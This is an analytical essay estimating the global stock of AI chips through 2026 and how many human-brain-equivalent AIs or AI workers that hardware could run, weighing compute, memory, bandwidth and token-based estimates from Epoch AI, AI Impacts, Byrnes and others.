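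The world's stock of AI chips could reach roughly 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei about 580,000 together, for a total of 4.5 million. The estimate assumes that quarterly sales then grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 26% each quarter, which would add 33 million H100e during 2026. If sales stayed at their late-2025 level, the stock would reach 38 million.

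Other recent figures fit the higher number. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would turn 20 million H100e into 52 million. This is a weak check because Li used the same sales data. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than raw speed, by 4.6 times. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice what Google's chips added three quarters earlier, and close to the general trend.

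*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 very large data centers together had about 12 million H100e, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e, while the extrapolation gives around 35 million for that month. Some of the data centers were still under construction, so 44 million could easily be an overestimate.

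### What the count leaves out and what it overstates

Epoch AI counts only the main AI chips of the largest designers. It leaves out gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, and the ordinary processors in computers and phones. Earlier estimates covered much more of this hardware, so they help show how much is missing from Epoch AI's count.

According to AI Impacts (2016), Hilbert and López made a detailed inventory of the world's computing devices and estimated that in 2007 they could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in total, a unit similar to FLOP/s. Specialized chips had 32 times the total capacity of general-purpose computers.

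AI Impacts estimated the world's computing capacity at the end of 2015 from hardware spending instead of an inventory. Spending that year was very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion, and the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, so the money could have bought 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. AI Impacts tripled this range on the assumption that hardware lasts three years, then lowered the bottom end because much hardware isn't the cheapest kind and earlier years' purchases were probably smaller. That put the bottom end below what Hilbert and López had found for 2007, and the world's capacity had probably not shrunk since then, so AI Impacts settled on 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It then converted this total into human minds. It has since marked the page as out of date.

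AI Impacts rejected a much higher estimate because of what the hardware would cost. In 2014, Vipul Naik had used the 2007 inventory to estimate the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. At 2015 prices, maintaining that much hardware would have cost between 13% and 1,300% of world economic output.

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) also starts from spending, but covers only GPUs and TPUs. It multiplies each year's spending on GPUs by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, then subtracts the chips that had probably worn out, assuming a GPU lasts about six years. The result is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹. TPUs account for less than 1% of it. The spending figures include gaming cards and seem to include the graphics units inside ordinary computers.

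Epoch AI's quarterly figures up to the same date add up to about 400,000 H100e, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth of AI Impacts' total. The comparison is loose, because AI Impacts measured GPUs at 32-bit precision and also counted AI chips from before 2022. Still, most of the world's GPU capacity in early 2023 was probably in gaming cards and personal computers. Leaving out that capacity matters less now, because the stock of AI chips has grown so quickly. Adding AI Impacts' entire 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would increase the stock at the end of 2025 by about 20%, and the extrapolated stock today by about 8%.

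Epoch AI's count is also too high because it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This makes little difference, since most of the chips are recent. The tracked chips sold by the end of 2023 amount to only about 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of them would lower the total for the end of 2025 by just 8%.

The delay before new chips start working matters more. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data center, where installation can take weeks or months. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the whole process takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. With a stock of nearly 50 million in December 2026, a three-month delay would leave about 40 million operating.

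### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

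China's share is larger when chips are counted by location rather than by owner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The location figures come from customs records and domestic production data, while the ownership figures come from estimates of who bought the chips.

The owners often aren't the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, and Google rents out much of what it owns. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and running models in December 2025:

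| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating chips if new chips take three months to install, and about half if they take six. The estimate for OpenAI is among the most certain because the company has disclosed how much electric power its data centers can draw. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the labs and other uses, such as choosing which ads to show.

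If OpenAI, probably the largest user, had found a brain-efficient algorithm at the end of 2025, it would have had only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating chips to run it on at first. That share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, these two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect their compute to keep growing this fast, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

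### Is the world on course for 100 million H100e?

In April 2025, Romeo Dean forecast in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. He expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.35 coming from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. He thought two manufacturing steps would limit production: advanced packaging, which joins a processor closely to its memory, and making the fast memory itself.

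So far, the stock has grown faster than he expected:

| End of year | AI 2027 forecast (H100e) | From Epoch AI's data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

When Dean wrote, 2023 and 2024 were already over. His figures for those years are higher than Epoch AI's, partly because Epoch AI leaves out chips from before 2022 and has no sales figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei from before 2024. For 2025, the first year he had to predict, he expected companies to produce 11 million H100e, and Epoch AI's figures imply that they sold about 13 million. Spending is also higher than he predicted. He expected $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in May that yearly spending would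 approach $1 trillion during 2026.

If the extrapolation for 2026 is right, sales would hardly have to grow in 2027 for the forecast to come true. Vendors would be selling about 11 million H100e a quarter by the end of 2026, and another year at that rate would bring the total to 98 million. If sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the total would pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027 and reach about 136 million by December. Even if installation took three months, more than 100 million would be running by the end of that year.

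Money might run out first, since spending on AI chips and data centers already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI warns that this spending is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly after 2026. A cut in spending would slow the growth in the stock of chips, but a new algorithm could still run on the chips already in data centers.

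## How many brain-equivalents could that hardware run?

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold enough AI chips to run about 20 million brain-equivalents, if a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 16-bit precision, the division is

20 million H100e × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100e ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain = 20 million brains.

Byrnes's lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, gives 200 million brain-equivalents, and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 200,000. These counts are based only on arithmetic speed. An AI also needs enough memory to hold what it knows, and its chips have to read that memory quickly enough. If every AI needed one byte of memory for each synapse in a brain, the same chips could hold only about 16,000 AIs.

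### Arithmetic alone

The stock of chips has grown since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026, which matches the 20 million sold by December 2025 if new chips take about three months to install. Extrapolating from sales gives nearly 50 million H100e in early December 2026, about 40 million of them operating.

Working chips also fall short of their peak speed. Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect measure because it comes from specifications on paper. Well-tuned training runs on large clusters reach very roughly 40% of the peak, so the last column of this table applies that utilization to the 40 million operating H100e:

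| FLOP/s per brain | 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | 50 million H100e (December 2026) | 40 million operating H100e at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 200 million | 500 million | 160 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 50 million | 16 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 500,000 | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 50,000 | 16,000 |
| 10²¹ | 20 | 50 | 16 |

The 10¹⁸ row uses the median of the brain estimates AI Impacts collected, and 10²¹ is about right if every neuron needs its own deep network. Correcting for installation and utilization cancels nearly a year of growth, since the last column is slightly lower than the first. If 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough, every number in the table doubles.

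A single company could run a sizable share of these AIs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025. At peak speed, those chips could run 17 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, 1.7 million at 10¹⁵ or 17,000 at 10¹⁷. At 10²¹, they could run only one, and it would have to span several data centers. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for June 2025 had 300,000 H100e, enough to run such an AI at less than a third of human speed.

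### How much memory does a mind need?

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, which holds the data the chip is working on. Twenty million H100s would hold 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bytes, enough for 160 million minds of 10 GB, 16 million of 100 GB, or 16,000 of 100 terabytes (TB). The 100 TB figure assumes one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Fifty million H100s would hold 400 million, 40 million or 40,000 minds of those sizes.

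Most of the stock consists of other chips, with a different ratio of memory to speed. For example, Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. Each of those TPUs would need 200 GB to have as much memory for its speed as H100. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory of three Nvidia chips and their memory bandwidth, the amount of data they can read from memory each second. Dividing by each chip's speed gives the last two columns:

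| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed | Memory per H100e | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1 H100e | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1 H100e | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | about 2.5 H100e | about 72 GB | about 3.2 TB/s |

The B200, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the memory of an H100 but slightly less memory relative to its speed. An all-B200 stock would hold about 10% fewer minds than calculated above, and an all-H200 stock would hold about 75% more. These differences are much smaller than the disagreement about how much memory a mind needs.

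In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB. He started from GPT-3, whose 175 billion adjustable numbers take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. He guessed that engineers could compress the model to 100 GB with little loss, and that it would still contain a hundred times more than any person knows about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. One person's knowledge of that kind would then take about 1 GB. Byrnes thinks at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so he estimated 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that accumulating 10 GB would require storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thought was, if anything, too fast.

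If Byrnes was right, the brain has about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. One reason might be that the brain has to learn the same thing many times over. The visual cortex has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which processes a different part of the view and has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A computer could store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact that is used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally simple explanation for most of the rest.

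A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the books would compress to about 3 GB of text, but possibly much more, since Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024, Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 GB to 100 GB.

Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his conclusions because he had already left room for error, but it could greatly change the number of minds the chips could run. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind, an H100 can do enough arithmetic for ten minds. Its 80 GB of memory would hold eight minds at 10 GB each, but none at 100 GB. If every AI needed 100 GB of its own, memory would reduce the count from 200 million to 16 million. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes expects to be sufficient, has only 24 GB. But 100 GB is his upper limit, so a typical mind might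 still fit.

Byrnes also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to track a huge number of guesses about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This could explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes expects the extra guesses to matter for less than 1% of the signals between neurons, so he thinks a program could use a small, compressed store the rest of the time.

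### Cannell's case for 1,000 GPUs

Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs, not the arithmetic. At 80 GB each, those GPUs hold 80 TB, or nearly one byte per synapse. If the AI kept learning while it ran, and so still needed 1,000 GPUs, 20 million H100e could run 20,000 such AIs.

In his comments on Byrnes's essay, Cannell agrees that a brain's information would probably fit into much less space, but he objects that compressed information takes more work to use. For example, a neural radiance field is a network that stores a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a computer has to run the entire network to find what is at a single point. With a larger data structure, such as a tree, the computer can go almost directly to the right entry. Cannell thinks brains and language models differ in the same way, because the language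 areas of the cortex use a large, sparsely connected circuit and a language model does mostly the same computation with a smaller, denser network.

The available comparison doesn't show that a compact program needs much more arithmetic per thought than a brain, as it should if Cannell is right. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3 uses a tenth as much arithmetic per thought as the language areas of the cortex. Cannell recalculated and found that the two use about the same amount, within the uncertainty. He added that the brain's larger network lets it learn language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3 does. So the brain's size may matter mostly for learning, and an AI that only used what it already knew might need much less memory than one that learned as quickly as a person.

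An engineer who works on chips for running AI also objected to Byrnes's low figure. He estimated that a brain's 68 trillion synapses would take 68 TB of memory, at one byte each. About 48 GPUs could do the arithmetic but would have only about 5% of that memory, so he put one brain at 960 GPUs, costing perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replied that existing models can recognize images, produce speech and control robots with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. The engineer conceded that an AI probably wouldn't need all 68 TB, but he still doubted that one gaming card would be enough.

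Another commenter thought Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, because nobody knows whether a language model from 2022 stores everything that human-level language requires. This is a fair criticism of the 10 GB estimate, but it doesn't support 100 TB in particular, because the synapse count is only a guide to how much memory it would take to copy the brain's circuits.

This table shows how many minds 20 million H100e could run if each mind had its own memory. Arithmetic or memory, whichever runs out first, limits the number.

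| FLOP/s per brain | 10 GB each | 100 GB each | 100 TB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 160 million | 16 million | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 16 million | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 200,000 | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |

Lowering the estimate of the brain's computation from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s raises the number of brain-equivalents 800-fold if a mind takes 10 GB of memory, but makes no difference if it takes 100 TB.

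### Reading the memory fast enough

Even if a mind fits in a chip's memory, the chip may not read it quickly enough. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP each second but can read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes from memory in that time. Suppose a program stores each connection's weight in one byte and does one multiplication and one addition each time it reads a weight. The chip would then perform 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak. To reach the peak, it would have to do about 150 such pairs of operations each time it read a weight.

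How much this matters depends on how much of its memory a mind uses at any moment. Byrnes notes that an RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. He doubts that thinking requires even that much. He infers that most of what the brain stores is dormant at any given time, because people often need a hint to remember something.

Cannell instead starts from the 10¹⁴ spikes that he and Byrnes think arrive at a brain's synapses each second. He assumes a GPU has to read about one byte from memory for each spike, which would take 100 RTX 4090s or about 30 H100s. By that standard, 20 million H100e have enough memory bandwidth for only 670,000 separate minds, though their arithmetic speed would allow 200 million.

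Cannell estimates that a GPU would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do the brain's 10¹⁴ operations, which would also lower the count. He thinks the cortex has at most a tenth of the connections of a dense grid, so a program would have to fill the rest with zeros. That turns 10¹⁴ synapses into 10¹⁵ numbers, which the GPU would process 100 times a second. The H100's sparsity feature wouldn't help, because the brain's wiring isn't regular enough. If Cannell is right, the count based on Byrnes's brain figure falls from 200 million to 200,000. The researcher known as davidad arrived at about the same requirement by allowing 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse.

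Byrnes answers that programmers wouldn't need to reproduce the brain's wiring. For example, if the brain represents something by activating a particular set of scattered neurons, a program could give it a serial number instead. Nobody has written a program like this with a brain's abilities, so there is no direct evidence of how much hardware it would save.

Memory and communication already limit what AI chips can do with today's models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents an Epoch AI index that rates chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s. By Li's growth figures, each unit of arithmetic became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents in a year. If a brain-efficient algorithm had similar needs, a count based only on FLOP/s would understate how quickly the number of AIs the chips could run is growing.

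### Copies and individuals

Identical copies of an AI can avoid much of the memory problem by sharing one set of weights. With this technique, called batching, a chip can use each weight it reads for every copy before reading the next weight. In the H100 example, running 150 copies together would keep the chip fully busy, while a single copy would leave it more than 99% idle.

If the weights take up 100 TB and each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single AI would need 1,250 H100s just to hold its weights, but would use less than 0.1% of their arithmetic capacity. A group of 2,500 H100s could run 2,500 copies that share one set of weights, with half the memory holding the weights and the other half providing 40 GB of working memory per copy. In groups of that size, 20 million H100s could run 20 million copies, compared with 16,000 if each copy had its own set of weights.

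The 40 GB may be more than each copy needs. Byrnes expects short-term information to take up relatively little space, but even one byte for each of the neocortex's roughly 20 billion neurons would take 20 GB, twice his original estimate for everything a person knows. At 20 GB each, four copies would fill an H100's memory but, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, use only 40% of its arithmetic capacity. A program that didn't track individual neurons might need much less memory.

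Batching also works less well for programs that save arithmetic by processing a synapse only when a spike arrives. Two copies thinking about different things would use different synapses at any moment, so a weight read for one copy would seldom be useful to the other. An operator might have to choose between skipping inactive synapses and sharing reads among copies.

Sharing becomes harder if each copy keeps learning by changing its weights as it works. Copies with different jobs soon have different weights, and each then needs its own memory and bandwidth. Byrnes considers such continuous learning essential for human-level AI. The AIs he has in mind might therefore need as much memory as the same number of separate people, even if they all started as copies of one program.

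As a compromise, each copy could store only its changes to a common set of weights. If the changes came to 1% of 100 TB, each individual would need 1 TB of its own, and 20 million H100s could hold up to 1.6 million individuals. The copies could also pool what they learned and update the shared weights together, gaining experience while staying identical. How well either method would work depends on the algorithm.

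### Communication between chips

An AI that occupies many chips has to send signals between them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine can follow the connections in a large network. In the standard test, a computer searches a random network by following every link. AI Impacts estimates, by counting spikes that cross synapses, that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer on this test in November 2014, a supercomputer called Sequoia that cost roughly $250 million, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, close to the bottom of the brain's range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

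AI Impacts had reasons to expect communication to limit large AIs. The number of links a computer needs grows faster than its number of processors, and the brain seems to spend at least a tenth of its energy sending signals. But the networks in the TEPS test connect nodes at random, with an average of 32 links per node, while a neuron has thousands. If the brain's connections are more local, they should be somewhat easier for a computer to follow. AI Impacts also ignored communication inside neurons, which could make its figure for the brain too low.

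Twenty million H100e could run about 70,000 to 2 million brains if each needs the 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that AI Impacts derived from the brain's TEPS. The FLOP/s range is probably too high as a measure of communication, because AI chips do most of their work with lower-precision numbers than the supercomputers behind the estimate used, and so get many more FLOP/s from similar links. The communication limit matters most if a mind needs 1,000 chips, because a mind that fits on one chip has little need to send signals to others.

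Electricity doesn't reduce the count further, because operating chips already have a power supply. It would also add little to the cost of an AI. Byrnes calculates that even a chip using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would use about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Many minds or fewer, faster ones

All these counts are for AIs that think at human speed. Hardware that could run 20 million of them could instead run 2 million at ten times human speed, or 20,000 at a thousand times. An AI at ten times human speed could finish ten weeks of reasoning in one week even if every step depended on the one before, while ten human-speed copies could do this only if they could divide up the work. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that AIs well below John von Neumann's level could greatly accelerate research, because they could think much faster than people.

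Memory bandwidth limits the speed of each AI as well as the number of AIs. Suppose an AI has 10 GB of weights and reads all of them ten times a second when thinking at human speed. An H100 can read those weights 335 times a second, so it could run this AI at no more than about 33 times human speed. Several chips could each read part of the weights, but they would have to exchange results at every step, and the delays would eventually cancel the gain. Speeding up one AI also gives less total thinking than running many copies at once. A chip can use one reading of the weights for 150 copies, but a single AI has to finish each step before starting the next, so the chip has to read the weights again for every step.

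Owners short of hardware could instead run AIs slowly. Byrnes gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 will be able to run a human-level AI at 20% of human speed or faster. Slower AIs need less arithmetic and bandwidth, but each still needs room for its memory.

### Earlier counts

In 2016, AI Impacts divided its estimate of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2015 by 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain. The result was 200 to 1,500 extra human-level minds, which would have increased the total number by at most 0.00002%.

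AI Impacts also combined its highest estimate of the world's computing capacity with the lowest brain estimate it knew of, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That gave enough computing to run 50 million minds, equal to about 1% of the human population. The least favorable combination, the low estimate of capacity and a brain that needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s, gave one fifty-thousandth of a mind.

Byrnes's count is in the hundreds of millions, which agrees with the 200 million we get by dividing the computing power of the stock at the end of 2025 by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Memory limits would lower the count a lot unless the AIs shared most of their weights or needed only about 10 GB each. Byrnes also stresses how many people own suitable hardware. When he wrote in early 2023, stores had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals. If he is right that one card can run a human-level AI, those cards could have run 130,000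 of them outside any data center.

The figure of 200 million brain-equivalents is about 130,000 times the upper end of AI Impacts' main estimate. Most of this difference comes from the figures used for the brain, since AI Impacts' was 10,000 times higher than Byrnes's. The 2025 stock of AI chips had only about 13 times the computing capacity of AI Impacts' high estimate for 2015.

### Which input matters most?

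For copies that share their weights, the number of FLOP/s per brain is by far the largest source of uncertainty. The plausible values from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ change the count by a factor of 1,000, and 10²¹ lowers it by another factor of 10,000. Using 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic changes the count by a factor of two, and an error in Epoch AI's sales estimates would probably change it by less. Utilization could matter more, but mainly if operators couldn't batch enough copies together. Even if the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, as fast as the quarterly sales that Bogaart and colleagues report, it would take seven and a half years to grow a thousandfold.

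If AIs each keep learning separately, memory can limit their number more than arithmetic does. At the central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 20 million H100s could run 20 million minds of 80 GB or less, but only 16,000 minds of 100 TB. That range depends on how much an AI must store to learn as a person does, so a more accurate count of the world's chips would do little to narrow it.

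## How many AI workers does the hardware already support with today's models?

The chips that might one day run brain-equivalents already run language models, some of which do work that companies used to pay people to do. A new algorithm would add to this labor, so the size of any jump depends on how much AI labor already exists. In early 2026, AI models were writing enough text to do the work of between 6 million and 200 million people, counting only tasks the models could do. The range is wide mainly because the amount of text a model needs to write to replace an hour of human work varies a lot between tasks.

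### Why training hardware can run so many copies

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of a word. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter (adjustable number) it uses, so running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4 more.

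Learning from a token therefore costs only three times as much as processing one, and training is expensive because the model learns from trillions of them. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens in T seconds, its training hardware performs 6 × N × D ÷ T FLOP/s. Running the finished model takes 2 × N FLOP per token, so the same hardware can afterwards process

(6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T tokens per second.

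Model size cancels out, so the training hardware for a larger model can run more copies only because developers also train larger models on more data.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 24,000 H100s could do this training in about a week and then run the model at 69 million tokens per second. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses a measured rate of about 2,000 tokens per second per H100, or 48 million for the cluster. That is enough to run 1.2 million copies at once at 40 tokens per second each.

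The measured rate is lower partly because it is hard to keep chips busy while a model writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the two stages of answering a request. In the first, the AI model can read all of the input at once, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, it has to write its answer one token at a time and reread its weights from memory at each step, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

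### Forecasts from before 2025

Several people used this asymmetry to predict how many AIs the world would have when developers first built a human-level one. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the computing power needed to create such an AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is roughly the result for a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP if each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Running that many copies for a year would take as much computation as the training did. If the developer had only 1% of that amount available, it could run a few million.

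Lukas Finnveden (2023) instead counted tokens. He assumed that the world had 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in GPUs and TPUs and that a developer used a quarter of it for a year to train one model. The training hardware could then run the model at about 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The formula above gives about 31 million tokens per second if the model learns from 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Finnveden meant his estimate as a rough lower bound, and it holds only if models continue to need as much training data as they did then.

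cash and Taylor collected other forecasts in 2024. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it, each producing 10 words per second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reached human level.

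These forecasts assume different speeds for human thought. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens per minute for a person's inner monologue, while Davidson assumed 10 words per second, which is eight times as fast. cash and Taylor estimated that OpenAI's models were producing 9 million tokens per second in 2024. That is equivalent to 675,000 workers at Davidson's speed, or 7.8 million at the speed of human typing. They also proposed dividing the count by another factor if a model needs more tokens than a person to do the same job. They considered factors up to 10,000 but had no way to choose among them.

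### From tokens to workers

Researchers have since measured how many tokens a model needs for tasks that take people a known amount of time. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used such data in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI. They estimated that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's hardware and the number of messages ChatGPT sent. They assumed that a person thinks at 380 words per minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a human one, OpenAI could have deployed 80 million digital workers.

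But on software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Denain and colleagues combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. They include the one-for-one approach because some work needs fewer tokens than the METR tasks. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would amount to.

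The same method works for the whole world. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026. Most of those are tokens that models read. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for Google's services, they were writing about 560 million per second, or 48 trillion a day. Dividing by the tokens needed for an eight-hour workday gives the middle column of this table:

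| Tokens written per hour of human work | Workers, from tokens served in early 2026 | Workers, if Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 did nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (human thinking speed) | 200 million | 2.2 billion |
| 100,000 (low end for METR tasks) | 60 million | 650 million |
| 1,000,000 (high end for METR tasks) | 6 million | 65 million |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that 3.4 million Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, could generate about 6 billion tokens per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 on requests with 25,000 tokens of input. Kimi K2.6 is an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5.

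Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, roughly confirm the total of 5 billion tokens per second. *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenRouter handled 28 trillion tokens a week in August, which one of its founders put at about 1% of the world's total. That implies 4.6 billion tokens per second worldwide. The match is partly luck, since usage was growing quickly and the 1% is a guess. Google's services for developers, for example, went from 16 billion tokens a minute to about 22 billion in one quarter, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that they had reached nearly 32 billion by October. At that pace, the number quadruples in a year.

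Other ways of counting give results in the lower part of the table's range. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 4 million H100e that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of at most 8 million experts at any moment, compared with about a billion knowledge workers in the world. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of 40 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the number of AI workers in early 2026 at only 6.8 million. It assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour. One of its methods is to calculate how many such workers the industry's $90 billion in annual revenue would pay for.

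The newest estimate is much higher because it covers hardware that companies are still building. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory production to estimate how many chips companies could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuous session of a model that uses tools and works through a task by itself. Running day and night, the most capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

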